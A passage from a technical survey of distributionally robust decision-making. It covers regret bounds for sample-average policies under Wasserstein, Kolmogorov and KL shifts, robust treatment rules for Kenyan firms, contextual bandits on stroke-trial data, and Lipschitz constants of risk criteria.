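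For pricing under W1, SAA has a worst-case regret of M, the largest possible. The example at the start of this section shows why when the common value is close to M. Charging √(Mε) less than the SAA price reduces worst-case regret to at most 4√(Mε). The proof extends the argument about lost buyers to any distribution of values. The share of future buyers with values below x − δ is at most the share of past buyers with values below x, plus ε/δ.

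No policy can improve on the square root. Suppose M = 10, ε = 0.01 and every past buyer has a value of 5. Future values might stay the same, or the values of 6.3% of buyers might drop to 4.84, a W1 shift of 0.01. If the seller charges 5 and the drop occurs, revenue is 4.68, but a price of 4.84 would have sold to everyone. If the seller charges 4.84 and the drop does not occur, revenue is again about 0.16 below the best. The data are the same in both cases, so the seller cannot choose a price that avoids this loss in both. Randomizing between prices can at most halve the loss, which gives the general lower bound of √(Mε)/4.

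Ski rental needs the opposite correction. In the earlier data, half of trips last two days and half last eight, so SAA rents for two days and then buys. Suppose trips can now be any length. If the short trips last 2.01 days instead, W1 is only 0.005, but every skier buys and the average cost rises from 4.5 to 7. Waiting until 2.01 days would have cost 4.51, so the regret is 2.49. Besbes and colleagues prove that the worst-case regret of SAA is at least b/2, which is 2.5 here. Extending the rental period by √(bε), or about 0.16 days, cuts the regret in this example to 0.07. In general, the extension limits worst-case regret to at most 4√(bε) + 2ε, and no policy can reduce it below √(bε)/4.

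SAA can also perform poorly for ski rental under Kolmogorov distance, for a different reason. When nearly all past trips are short, never buying may be the best rule on the data. If a fraction ε of trips are then very long, each can cost up to M, so the worst-case regret of SAA is at least Mε. Capping the rental period removes the dependence on M and limits regret to at most b(log(1/ε) + 2)ε.

These corrections require knowing what kind of shift to expect. The price cut that protects against W1 shifts has regret of order √ε under Kolmogorov distance, whereas SAA has regret of order ε. Besbes and colleagues leave open whether one policy can do well under several distances without knowing which applies.

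### Hölder rewards and spread-out outcomes

A safety margin changes the policy, but two other conditions give a bound for the original policy. One applies to rewards that are continuous but too steep to be Lipschitz, and the other to rewards that jump where outcomes are not concentrated.

Suppose the reward of each policy is Hölder continuous, so that it changes by at most H · d(z, z̃)^α, with α between 0 and 1. For the cheapest coupling of P and Q,

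|V(π; P) − V(π; Q)| ≤ H · E[d(z, z̃)^α] ≤ H · (E[d(z, z̃)])^α = H · W1(P, Q)^α.

The second inequality is Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average. The argument from value to regret then goes through as before, and gives

R(π; Q) ≤ R(π; P) + 2H · W1(P, Q)^α.

If the reward is the square root of an outcome between 0 and 1, then H = 1 and α = 1/2, so a shift of 0.01 can change the value by up to 0.1. Moving all the mass from 0 to 0.01 changes it by exactly 0.1. As α approaches zero, the bound shrinks more slowly with the shift, and in the limit it allows a jump.

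Besbes and colleagues treat Hölder rewards only under Kolmogorov distance. For outcomes in [0, 1] and H = 1, they approximate each reward with polynomials and obtain a regret bound for SAA of order ε^(α/(α+2)). They note that this rate is not tight, since it gives ε^(1/3) for Lipschitz rewards, where regret is linear in ε. On [0, 1], W1 is at most the Kolmogorov distance, so the inequality above bounds regret by 2ε^α, which is a better rate for every α.

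The second condition is a limit on how many outcomes can lie near the jump. Suppose buyers' values have a density of at most κ under P. For outcomes on a line, W1 is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. If these functions differ by h at some price, the difference can shrink at a rate of at most κ in one of the two directions away from that price. The area between them therefore contains a triangle of height h and base h/κ, so

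h²/(2κ) ≤ W1(P, Q), or h ≤ √(2κ · W1(P, Q)).

The share of buyers willing to pay any given price therefore changes by at most √(2κ · W1), and revenue at price x changes by at most x√(2κ · W1). With unlimited data and no safety margin, the regret of SAA is at most 2M√(2κ · W1), regardless of the density of Q.

If values are spread evenly between 5 and 10, the density is 0.2. When every value falls by 0.01, any fixed price in that range loses 0.2% of all buyers, whereas the price of 10 in the first example lost all of them. The worst-case bound still needs the square root, because a shift can be concentrated on buyers near the price. At a price of 7, a W1 shift of 0.01 can push the 6.3% of buyers with values between 7 and 7.32 just below 7. If no individual value can move by more than ε, at most a share κε of buyers falls below the price, and the loss is again linear in ε.

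### Matching the distance to the reward

The Lipschitz condition belongs to W1, and other distances go with other conditions. For a class F of functions, an integral probability metric is the largest difference in mean that any function in the class can have under P and Q:

D_F(P, Q) = sup over f in F of |E_P[f(z)] − E_Q[f(z)]|.

If every policy's reward is C times a function in F, then a policy's value changes by at most C · D_F(P, Q), simply by definition. The decomposition of regret does not depend on the distance, so

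R(π; Q) ≤ R(π; P) + 2C · D_F(P, Q).

The table below lists four common choices of F. Its last two columns show the distances for two shifts in a market where every buyer values the good at 10.

| Functions in the class | Distance | What C measures | All values fall to 9.99 | 1% of values fall to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range at most 1 | Total variation | Highest reward minus lowest | 1 | 0.01 |
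| Rises and falls add up to at most 1 | Kolmogorov | Sum of all rises and falls | 1 | 0.01 |
| Lipschitz constant at most 1 | W1 | Lipschitz constant | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Unit ball of a kernel space | Maximum mean discrepancy | Norm in the kernel space | 0.01 | 0.014 |

The second row shows why SAA works for pricing under Kolmogorov distance. Revenue at price x is a single step of height x, so its rises and falls add up to x, which is at most M. The regret bound is therefore 2Mε. But this bound gives the seller no protection against the fall to 9.99. The Kolmogorov distance between the two distributions is then 1, the largest possible, so the bound becomes 20, which is more than the seller could lose. Using Kolmogorov distance makes the linear bound hold for a reward that jumps, but small moves across the jump then count as large shifts.

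The last row uses a kernel, a function k(z, z̃) that measures how similar two outcomes are. The numbers in the table are for the Gaussian kernel exp(−(z − z̃)²/2). The functions in its space are weighted sums of bumps, f(z) = Σ aᵢ k(zᵢ, z), together with their limits, and the squared norm of such a sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ). Maximum mean discrepancy has a formula that requires no search over functions:

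MMD² = E[k(z, z′)] + E[k(z̃, z̃′)] − 2E[k(z, z̃)],

where z and z′ are independent draws from P, and z̃ and z̃′ are independent draws from Q. This makes it easy to estimate from samples. However, the functions in a Gaussian kernel space are extremely smooth, so the resulting regret bound covers fewer rewards than the one for W1, and a posted price is not among them.

Different classes can generate the same distance, and the largest such class gives the best bound. The classes in the first three rows of the table are the largest, as Müller also proved in 1997. Besbes and colleagues use them to test whether SAA is safe. Their results also cover rewards that are only close to the class. If every reward is within δ of C times a function in the class, the regret of SAA is at most 2Cε + 4δ, and one can choose δ to minimize this bound. Any Lipschitz approximation to a reward with a jump of size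 J is off by at least J/2 somewhere, so the bound for pricing and ski rental under W1 never falls below 2J. This alone does not prove that SAA fails, but the examples above do.

### Policy learning with KL and other f-divergences

KL divergence belongs to a different family. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0, the f-divergence of Q from P is the average of f(Q(z)/P(z)) under P. KL divergence uses f(t) = t log t, and the χ² divergence uses (t − 1)². Like KL, all f-divergences ignore how far apart the outcomes are. Apart from multiples of total variation, no f-divergence is an integral probability metric, but Pinsker's inequality connects KL to total variation:

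TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(Q‖P)/2).

For rewards between 0 and B, regret under Q is therefore at most R(π; P) + B√(2 · KL(Q‖P)), whether or not the rewards are continuous. Besbes and colleagues show that √ε is the correct rate for SAA in all three of their problems when the KL divergence is at most ε.

Most work on policy learning with KL divergence has a different aim, which is to find the policy with the highest worst-case value over a ball of radius ρ around P. Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, learn such a policy from records of past decisions. Each record contains a person's characteristics, the action taken and the resulting reward, but not what other actions would have earned. The calculation relies on a duality formula,

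min over Q with KL(Q‖P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[r] = max over α > 0 of −α log E_P[exp(−r/α)] − αρ,

where r is the policy's reward and α is now a number to optimize. The right-hand side involves only the distribution of rewards under P. The worst Q keeps the same outcomes and changes their weights, multiplying each by a factor proportional to exp(−r/α), so low rewards become more common. Nothing moves from one outcome to a nearby one, so it does not matter how steeply the reward changes between them. If a policy succeeds half the time and ρ is about 0.02, for example, the worst Q lowers its success rate to about 40%.

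Estimating this worst-case value from data requires other conditions. In the analysis by Blanchet and colleagues, rewards lie in a fixed range, and the past decision-maker chose every action with at least some minimum probability for every kind of person. The learner knows these probabilities. Among people with the same characteristics, the action taken must be independent of the potential rewards. For each kind of person and each action, the reward's density must stay above a positive minimum over its whole range or, if the reward is discrete, each possible value must have at least some minimum probability. The learned policy's worst-case value then falls short of the best achievable one by order n^(−1/2), and no method can improve on this rate in general.

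Often nobody knows the probabilities behind past decisions. Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, estimate them and combine them with a model of the rewards. The bound then depends on the product of the two estimation errors, so it keeps its n^(−1/2) rate if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). The reward model is difficult to estimate because it has to predict exp(−r/α) for a whole range of α. The Lipschitz condition in the proof concerns how exp(−r/α) changes with α, and it holds automatically if α stays away from zero. In simulations with a small radius, the method improved worst-case value by about 1% over the simpler approach with estimated probabilities. The gain shrank at larger radii, and the running time grew with n², compared with n for the simpler approach.

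Both methods let characteristics and rewards shift together. Mu, Chandak and colleagues, in *Factored DRO*, point out a weakness of this when rewards are binary, such as whether someone votes. The worst Q then increases the weight of all failures by the same factor. A policy's worst-case success rate depends only on its success rate in training, and the two rise together, so the robust method chooses the same policy as ordinary learning. Mu and colleagues avoid this by using one KL ball for people's characteristics and another for the rewards given those characteristics.

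*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distribution of characteristics fixed and lets only the distribution of rewards given characteristics shift, within a KL ball of radius ρ for each kind of person. Every such shift also lies in the joint ball of radius ρ, because the overall divergence is the average of the divergences for each kind of person. The joint ball also contains many other shifts, so its worst-case value is lower, and needlessly low if characteristics are known to be stable. The method requires the lowest possible reward to have probability below e^(−ρ). Otherwise, a shift within the ball could give everyone of some kind the lowest reward.

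*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) does the reverse. It lets characteristics shift while the average effect of treatment for each kind of person stays the same. The analysis assumes bounded outcomes and covers KL, χ² and conditional value at risk, which averages over the worst-off fraction of the population. It also uses a Lipschitz condition, but the condition applies to how the policy changes with its own parameters.

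| Work | What can shift | Shortfall in worst-case value | Past action probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanchet and colleagues | Characteristics and rewards jointly | n^(−1/2) | Known |
| Kallus and colleagues | Characteristics and rewards jointly | n^(−1/2), if the estimates are accurate enough | Estimated |
| Mu and colleagues | Characteristics and rewards separately | √(log n/n), for finitely many kinds of people | Not needed |
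| Wang and colleagues | Rewards given characteristics | n^(−1/2) | Estimated |
| Mandal | Characteristics | n^(−1/2), or faster if few effects are near zero | Estimated |

The faster rate in the last row depends on how rare small treatment effects are. If the share of people with an effect smaller than t is at most proportional to t^m, the shortfall is of order n^(−(1+m)/(2+m)), up to logarithms and given accurate enough estimates. For m = 1 this is n^(−2/3). The policy class must also contain the rule that treats exactly those who benefit. When only characteristics shift, that rule is best in every population, so robustness to the shift does not conflict with ordinary performance.

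All the rates in this table describe error from limited data. They do not show how regret grows with the shift, and they use a weaker notion of regret, which compares the worst-case values of two policies even if those occur under different distributions. Suppose action A always yields 5, while B yields 10 or 1 with equal probability. With ρ at about 0.02, the probability of B's high reward can fall to 40%, so B's worst-case value is 4.6. The robust choice is A, and its shortfall in worst-case value is zero. But the probability could also rise to 60%, in which case B would earn 6.4 on average and choosing A would have a regret of 1.4. Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that regret against the best policy for each Q does not vanish as n grows, but they leave it aside. Besbes and colleagues study this regret.

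Kallus and colleagues note that as the radius ρ grows, the worst-case values of all policies approach the lowest possible reward, and the criterion stops distinguishing between them. In Mandal's bound for KL, the error from limited data grows in proportion to e^ρ. Blanchet and colleagues suggest estimating ρ from differences between past populations, or choosing the largest ρ for which the drop in the best worst-case value stays within a set limit.

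Even a large ρ does not protect against outcomes that never occur in training, because any distribution that gives them positive probability has infinite KL divergence from the training distribution. If every past buyer values the good at 10, a KL ball of any finite radius contains only the training distribution. The robust price is then still 10, and revenue drops to zero if buyers' values fall by 0.01. With a W1 ball of radius 0.01, the price with the highest worst-case revenue is 9.68.

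## Treatment policies when outcomes or people's characteristics shift

A planner who expects the population to change can look for the policy with the highest worst-case value over a Wasserstein ball. If only outcomes can shift, this is the same policy that performs best in training. If people's characteristics can shift too, people can cross the line between treatment and no treatment, and a small shift can lower the policy's value much more.

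### The dual of the worst-case problem

Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization chooses a policy π to maximize V_ε(π), its worst-case value over a W1 ball of radius ε. The ball is usually centred on the observed data. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) interprets the radius as a transport budget, which has to cover sampling error as well as any real shift.

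Searching through every distribution in the ball is impossible, but duality reduces the problem to a search for a single number λ, which acts as a price per unit of distance:

V_ε(π) = sup over λ ≥ 0 of E_P[inf over z̃ of (r_π(z̃) + λ · d(z, z̃))] − λε.

It is easy to show that V_ε(π) cannot be lower than the right-hand side. Take any Q in the ball and the cheapest coupling of P and Q. For each pair, r_π(z̃) + λ · d(z, z̃) is at least as large as the infimum in the formula. Averaging over the pairs gives

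V(π; Q) + λ · W1(P, Q) ≥ E_P[inf over z̃ of (r_π(z̃) + λ · d(z, z̃))],

and W1(P, Q) is at most ε. The harder part is to show that the best λ leaves no gap. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* proves this for Wasserstein distances of every order and for any central distribution, provided that the reward is lower semicontinuous, a weak form of continuity. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* notes that the key step of the proof works even without this condition, which is helpful because treatment rules make rewards jump.

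If the reward has Lipschitz constant L, setting λ = L makes every move cost at least as much as it lowers the reward. The infimum is then simply r_π(z), and the formula recovers the earlier bound on the change in value:

V_ε(π) ≥ V(π; P) − Lε.

The formula also works for rewards that jump. Suppose every buyer values a good at 10 and the price is 9.68. For each buyer, the infimum is the smaller of 9.68, the revenue if the buyer's value stays the same, and 0.32λ, the penalty for moving the value just below the price. The best λ makes the two equal, so it is the size of the jump divided by the distance to it, 9.68/0.32, or about 30. With ε = 0.01, the worst-case revenue is about 9.68 − 0.30 = 9.38, as in the earlier table. The ratio of jump size to distance is also what matters for treatment rules.

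### When only outcomes shift

Adjaho and Christensen first keep everyone's characteristics x fixed by setting the distance between people with different x to infinity. The distance between people with the same x is |y₀ − ỹ₀| + |y₁ − ỹ₁|, the total change in the two potential outcomes.

At a given x, the reward is one of these two outcomes and changes by at most the distance, so L = 1 and the worst-case value is at least V(π; P) − ε. A simple shift reaches this bound if outcomes can be arbitrarily low. It lowers y₁ by ε for everyone whom π treats and y₀ by ε for everyone else, and leaves the other potential outcome alone. Each person moves by exactly ε and each reward falls by ε. Hence

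V_ε(π) = V(π; P) − ε for every policy π.

Subtracting the same number from every policy's value does not change their order, so the policy with the highest value in training also has the highest worst-case value, for any ε. A learned policy's shortfall in worst-case value equals its regret in training, so the guarantees of ordinary learning methods also apply to the worst case. These results hold however abruptly the policy changes with x, because x cannot move. Adjaho and Christensen extend the result to Wasserstein distances of other orders, and to problems where characteristics shift in a known way and the analyst reweights the data accordingly.

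When outcomes have a lowest possible value, V_ε(π) is the larger of V(π; P) − ε and that lowest value. If outcomes are 0 or 1, the average can fall by 0.1 when a tenth of people go from success to failure, even though no individual outcome can fall by 0.1. The ranking of policies stays the same, except that several may tie at the lowest value.

Another exception arises when the planner cares about the gain over treating nobody, E_P[(y₁ − y₀)π(x)]. If outcomes are unbounded, the worst-case gain of a policy that treats anyone is its ordinary gain minus ε. A policy that treats nobody has a gain of zero under every distribution. If the best policy gains 30 KSh in training and ε is 50 KSh, its worst-case gain is −20 KSh, so treating nobody is better by this criterion. If outcomes are bounded, treating only a few people also limits the possible loss. For example, if outcomes are 0 or 1 and a policy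 treats 2% of people, its gain cannot fall below −0.02.

In these problems, the effect y₁ − y₀ can change by at most the distance moved, so a shift within radius ε changes the average effect by at most ε. If outcomes are unbounded, some shift in the ball changes it by exactly ε in either direction. A planner can therefore set ε by asking how different the average effect might be in the new population.

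### Regret under a single distribution

As with the KL methods, comparing policies by their worst-case values can mean evaluating each policy under a different distribution. With ε at 200 KSh, the values of training every Kenyan firm and training none both fall by 200 KSh in the worst case, so training everyone still leads by 157 KSh. But if profits fall by 200 KSh with training and stay the same without it, training everyone has a regret of 43 KSh.

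Since L = 1, the general bound from earlier allows regret to grow by 2 · W1. We can halve this by looking at the difference between two policies' rewards. For a given x, two policies either make the same choice, in which case the difference is zero, or one treats and the other does not, in which case it is y₁ − y₀ or y₀ − y₁. When the outcomes move to ỹ₀ and ỹ₁, this difference changes by at most |y₀ − ỹ₀| + |y₁ − ỹ₁|, which is exactly the distance. The differences therefore have Lipschitz constant D = 1, and

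R(π; Q) ≤ R(π; P) + W1(P, Q).

The general bound allows the chosen policy's value to fall by ε while the best rival's rises by ε. Here the two changes can total at most ε, so a shift that lowers y₁ by ε for everyone cannot also raise y₀. The factor would be 2 if the distance counted only the larger of the two changes, as in the earlier example with actions A and B. With more than two treatments, the factor is still 1 if the distance adds up the changes in all potential outcomes, because comparing two policies involves at most two potential outcomes per person.

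For unbounded outcomes, this bound cannot be improved. Suppose a policy and its rival treat a share s of people differently. Raising the outcomes these people would get under the rival by ε/s shifts outcomes by ε on average and increases the rival's lead by ε. So a policy that is not optimal on the training distribution has a worst-case regret of R(π; P) + ε, while one that leads its closest rival by Δ has a worst-case regret of max(0, ε − Δ). The policy that is optimal on the training distribution therefore also has the lowest worst-case regret, at least among policies that do not randomize. In the Kenyan example, training every firm remains better than training none for any outcome shift up to 157 KSh, twice the 78.5 KSh guaranteed by the general bound.

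### When characteristics shift too

Now suppose that x can also move, and add ‖x − x̃‖ to the distance. The reward can now jump where the policy switches between treatment and no treatment, so it generally has no finite Lipschitz constant. For unbounded outcomes, Adjaho and Christensen derive the formula

V_ε(π) = sup over λ ≥ 1 of E_P[min{y₀ + λ · dist₀(x), y₁ + λ · dist₁(x)}] − λε,

where dist₀(x) is the distance from x to the nearest characteristics that π leaves untreated, and dist₁(x) is the distance to the nearest ones it treats. If π treats someone, their dist₁ is zero. If it treats everyone, there is nowhere to go without treatment and dist₀ is infinite.

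The formula can be read as the problem of an adversary who wants to lower the policy's value and has a budget of ε for shifting the distribution. For each person π treats, the minimum selects the more damaging of two options. Leaving the person alone gives an outcome of y₁, while moving them just across the boundary gives y₀ plus a penalty of λ · dist₀(x). For untreated people, the roles are reversed. The adversary can also lower outcomes directly, which reduces the value by 1 per unit of distance. If λ were below 1, the adversary would gain by doing this without limit, so λ must be at least 1. The final term, λε, accounts for the budget, and the supremum finds the λ that keeps the adversary within it.

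Moving a treated person across the boundary is worthwhile when

(y₁ − y₀) / dist₀(x) > λ.

The worst shift therefore starts with the people whose treatment effect is largest relative to their distance from the boundary, then moves to those with smaller ratios until the budget runs out. Suppose 1% of firms lie 20 KSh inside the boundary of a training programme that raises their profits by 400 KSh. Moving all of them out uses 0.2 KSh of the budget per firm in the population and lowers average profit by 4 KSh, a loss of 20 KSh for each KSh of shift. Once the ratio of effect to distance falls to 1, lowering outcomes directly does just as much damage per unit of shift.

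A linear bound still holds if nobody in training is close to the boundary. If everyone is at least t away from it and no individual effect is larger than B in size, then setting λ to the larger of 1 and B/t gives

V_ε(π) ≥ V(π; P) − max(1, B/t) · ε.

But if people who gain B from treatment have density κ up to the treatment boundary, moving everyone within t of the boundary across it requires a Wasserstein shift of κt²/2 and loses κtB. A shift of size ε can therefore cause a loss of B√(2κε), the same square root as for posted prices. The loss per unit of shift grows without bound as ε approaches zero.

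All of this depends on how the analyst weighs characteristics against outcomes. Doubling the distance assigned to changes in x halves every ratio. When x and the outcome have different units, Adjaho and Christensen recommend scaling the distance so that, for a single characteristic, one standard deviation of x counts as much as one standard deviation of the untreated outcome.

Two artificial populations, P_a and P_b, illustrate the role of the boundary. Each has 12 equally common types of people, and everyone's untreated outcome is zero. Treatment helps people for whom x₁ + x₂ is at least zero and harms the others, so the best rule treats only the first group. This rule has the same value in both populations. Treating everyone has a value of 0.25 in both. But in P_b, people with large effects are closer to the boundary between the two groups. For small shifts, the rule's worst-case value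 falls by 5 per unit of ε in P_b, twice as fast as in P_a. At ε = 0.5, the rule still has a positive worst-case value in P_a, whereas treating everyone has −0.25. In P_b, treating everyone is the best linear rule in the worst case once ε exceeds 5/14, or about 0.36. For smaller shifts, the best rule in P_b still has a boundary, but it is moved slightly so that people who benefit from treatment are farther inside the treated region.

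### People with the same characteristics but different effects

Ordinary value depends only on the average effect at each x, but V_ε also depends on how individual effects vary around that average. Suppose a group of treated firms is 100 KSh from the boundary and each gains 50 KSh from training. The ratio of gain to distance is 0.5, so the worst shift leaves them where they are. If half instead gain 250 KSh and half lose 150 KSh, the average gain is still 50 KSh, but the ratio for the first half is 2.5, and moving only those firms out of the programme does more damage than lowering profits. The minimum in the formula is concave in the individual effect, so by Jensen's inequality extra variation can only lower V_ε.

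When Adjaho and Christensen add random variation to the treated outcomes in P_a without changing any averages, the rule that is best in training eventually does worse than both treating everyone and treating nobody.

No experiment can measure this variation directly, because one potential outcome is always missing, but the data do limit V_ε to a range. V_ε is highest if each person has the same rank with and without treatment among people with the same characteristics, and lowest if the ranks are reversed. For example, a trained firm at the 70th percentile of trained profits would have been at the 70th percentile of untrained profits under the first assumption and at the 30th under the second. Under either assumption, the analyst can fill in the missing outcomes and choose the policy that maximizes an estimate of V_ε. The learned policy's shortfall in worst-case value shrinks at least as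 fast as the slowest of three errors, which come from the imputed effects, the average untreated outcome and the complexity of the policy class.

Assuming an adversary who can pick out exactly the people who benefit most may be too pessimistic. Adjaho and Christensen therefore also consider a version that replaces each individual effect with the average effect for people with the same x. This avoids the problem of missing outcomes, but it no longer protects against shifts that select people by their individual effects.

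### Which Kenyan firms to train

In the Kenyan data, the characteristic and the outcome are both profits, so Adjaho and Christensen give a shilling of either the same weight. As the radius, they suggest the four-year drift in average profits among untrained people, which is about 50 KSh, or slightly less than a third of the average effect of 157 KSh. This is better read as a minimum. The average of a single outcome has Lipschitz constant 1, so a 50 KSh drift in that average means that W1 is at least 50 KSh, and it could be much larger.

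If firms keep their ranks, the interval rule that did best in the data has a worst-case value at ε = 25 more than 100 KSh below its value in that data. Training everyone loses only 25 KSh, because firms have no boundary to cross. The interval rule loses so much because its upper limit lies just above a large group of firms that benefit from training on average but have very different individual effects, so small changes in earlier profit can push the firms that benefit most out of the programme.

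| Radius ε (KSh) | Rule with the highest worst-case value, if firms keep their ranks |
|---|---|
| 0 | Train firms with earlier profits from 40 to 3,034 KSh |
| 0.1 | Train firms with earlier profits below 3,299 KSh |
| 0.5 | Train firms with earlier profits below 3,246 KSh |
| 1 or more | Train everyone |

Even at the smallest radii, the best rule improves on training everyone by less than 10 KSh in the worst case. At a radius of 50 KSh, training everyone has a worst-case gain of 157 − 50 = 107 KSh over training no one. The interval rule's worst-case gain is lower but stays positive up to a radius of about 70 KSh. If ranks are reversed, the standard deviation of individual effects rises from about 707 to 3,225 KSh. Worst-case values then fall much faster, and training everyone is the best choice when ε is at least 0.5.

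The change in policy is modest, since the interval rule already trains 98% of firms. It is also based on worst-case value, and regret may favor a different policy. A shift could raise the earlier profits of many firms that training harms above 3,034 KSh. A rule that excludes them would then beat training everyone, perhaps by a lot. The value of training everyone falls by at most ε, but its regret has no such linear bound because the rewards of other policies are discontinuous.

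### Wasserstein balls for contextual bandits

Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, allow more than two actions and prove guarantees for finite samples. In a contextual bandit, people's characteristics are called contexts, and the data again include only the outcome of the action taken. The method uses one ball for the distribution of contexts and a separate ball for the outcomes of each action in each context. It measures shifts by W2², the smallest average squared distance over all couplings, so the radius is on this squared scale.

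The calculation applies the dual twice. It first finds the worst-case average loss of each action in each context, then holds these losses fixed and finds the worst distribution of contexts. Because the outcomes of different actions shift separately, the method does not depend on how one person's potential outcomes are related, so it ignores the variation in individual effects that matters so much for the joint ball. Daido Kido's 2022 method, which Adjaho and Christensen compare with their own, also has this property. It combines Wasserstein balls for outcomes with an f-divergence ball for characteristics, so it cannot include characteristics that never occur in training.

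Shen and colleagues assume that there are finitely many possible contexts and outcomes, all known to the analyst, and that costs lie between 0 and a known maximum. They do not require costs to be Lipschitz. The analyst must also know the cost of every possible outcome, including those that never occur in the data, because the worst shift may move people to those outcomes. Every context must have at least some minimum probability, and the past decision-maker must have chosen every action with at least some minimum probability in each context.

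Under these assumptions, the errors in estimating a policy's worst-case cost and the best achievable worst-case cost are both of order n^(−1/2). The bound grows with the number of contexts and outcomes but does not depend on the radius, whereas the corresponding KL bound of Mu and colleagues becomes useless as the radius goes to zero. Like the KL guarantees, it limits estimation error but does not limit regret under any particular Q.

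Finding the worst destination for each context is slow when there are many contexts, so Shen and colleagues replace the maximum in the dual with a smooth approximation and optimize it using random samples of contexts. *Multistage Conditional Compositional Optimization* (2026) treats a similar problem, with separate W2 balls for contexts and outcomes, as one case of a broader class. It also mentions variants that smooth the transport distance itself.

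The experiment uses the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 19,435 patients. Shen and colleagues compare giving both aspirin and heparin with giving neither. A patient's loss is the number of different complications within 14 days, such as another stroke or a bleed, plus 3 if the patient dies. To create a shift, they remove from the training set half of the patients who were not fully conscious. A policy that assigns treatment at random has an average loss of 0.28 in training and 0.38 in the test set, so a valid worst-case estimate should be at least 0.38.

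| Method | Smallest radius | Middle radius | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, observed contexts only (0.03, 0.05, 0.1) | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Wasserstein, smoothed (0.03, 0.05, 0.1) | 0.59 | 0.76 | 1.05 |
| Separate KL balls (0.01, 0.1, 1) | 0.30 | 0.374 | 0.74 |

All the Wasserstein estimates are valid, while the KL estimates at the two smaller radii are too low. But the middle KL estimate is too low by less than 0.01, and the lowest Wasserstein estimate is about 40% above the true cost. The radii of the two methods are not comparable, so the table does not show that one distance is better. The Wasserstein distance does have the advantage that its radius is easier to choose. The value 0.03 is the distance between two random halves of the training set, which measures sampling error and so gives a lower limit for the radius. The KL divergence between two such halves is typically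 infinite, because some contexts occur in only one of them.

At this radius, the learned policy always treats fully conscious patients and treats the others with probability 0.8. Its worst-case cost is 0.54, compared with 0.59 for random treatment. The finite-sample guarantee is weak here because the training set has 4,340 patients and there are 9,936 distinct contexts. One term of the error bound is the maximum cost times the square root of the ratio of contexts to training patients. Before contexts are grouped, this term alone is about 1.5 times the maximum cost. Shen and colleagues had to group similar patients to make the problem manageable.

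A simpler test uses 51 outcomes evenly spaced from 0 to 10, with a cost equal to the square of the outcome. The true average cost after the shift is 35.58. Given the exact size of the shift, the Wasserstein method estimates a worst-case cost of 43.36 and the KL method 49.84. If the highest training outcome moves from 10 to 12, the Wasserstein estimate rises only to 43.72, while the KL estimate rises to 53.07. The KL ball allows extra weight on the new outlier no matter how far it is from the other outcomes, whereas moving probability farther uses more of the Wasserstein budget.

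## Rewards defined on a whole distribution of outcomes

So far, a policy's value has been the average of a reward over individual outcomes, but some goals can't be written this way. For example, a government may care about the average profit of the poorest tenth of firms. No reward for a single firm can express this, because whether a firm is in the poorest tenth depends on how the others do. We express such goals with a utility U, which assigns a number to a whole distribution of outcomes.

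Let P_π be the distribution of outcomes that policy π produces when the population follows P. The value of π is then U(P_π). The utility has Lipschitz constant L_U if

|U(ν₁) − U(ν₂)| ≤ L_U · W(ν₁, ν₂) for all distributions ν₁ and ν₂,

where W is either W1 or W2. An expected reward, U(ν) = E_ν[r(z)], is the special case in which U is linear, meaning that the utility of a mixture is the weighted average of the utilities of its parts. If r has Lipschitz constant L, the coupling proof gives L_U = L under W1.

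The step from value to regret never used linearity, so it gives

R(π; Q) ≤ R(π; P) + 2L_U · sup over π′ in Π of W(P_π′, Q_π′).

In treatment problems where only outcomes can shift, a coupling of P and Q also couples P_π′ with Q_π′ and moves outcomes no further. Under W1, the supremum is therefore at most W1(P, Q). The factor 2 again drops to 1 if U never falls when outcomes improve. A rival's lead over π can then grow only if outcomes get worse under π or better under the rival, and as with expected rewards, these changes together cannot exceed the distance moved.

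### Which criteria are Lipschitz

The table lists Lipschitz constants for some common criteria when outcomes are single numbers. "None" means no finite constant works. The variance entries and the whole Kolmogorov column require outcomes between 0 and D.

| Criterion | W1 | W2 | Kolmogorov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | D |
| Average of the worst share α | 1/α | 1/√α | D/α |
| Median or another quantile | none | none | none |
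| Probability of reaching a threshold | none | none | 1 |
| Variance | 2D | D | at most 3D² |
| Standard deviation | none | 1 | none |

Several of these follow from a formula for distributions on a line. The quantile function ν⁻¹(t) is the outcome that a share t of the population does not exceed. The cheapest way to move one distribution onto another matches outcomes of equal rank, so

W1(ν₁, ν₂) = ∫ |ν₁⁻¹(t) − ν₂⁻¹(t)| dt,

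with t running from 0 to 1. For W2, one squares the difference and takes the root of the integral.

Conditional value at risk, the average of the worst share α of outcomes, is the integral of the quantile function ν⁻¹(t) from 0 to α, divided by α. As *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) notes, two such integrals differ by at most W1, so the criterion is Lipschitz in W1 with constant 1/α. Prashanth and Bhat (2019), in *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates*, reach the same constant without quantiles. They write the criterion as the optimum, over a threshold, of the expectation of a piecewise linear function whose steepest slope is 1/α. At each threshold, the expectation changes by at most W1/α between two distributions, so the optimum does too.

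For the poorest tenth of firms, the constant is 10. If each of these firms loses 500 KSh and the others lose nothing, W1 is only 50 KSh, but the utility falls by 500.

A reward with a large Lipschitz constant is not always more sensitive in practice, because changes among high outcomes do not affect the average of the worst share of outcomes. *Distribution-First Framework for Learning Risk-Sensitive Individualized Treatment Rules* (Fang, Chen and Liu, 2026) simulates a case in which the training outcomes contained occasional very large positive errors and the deployment outcomes did not. Treatment rules that maximized the average of the worst outcomes did substantially better than a rule that maximized the mean.

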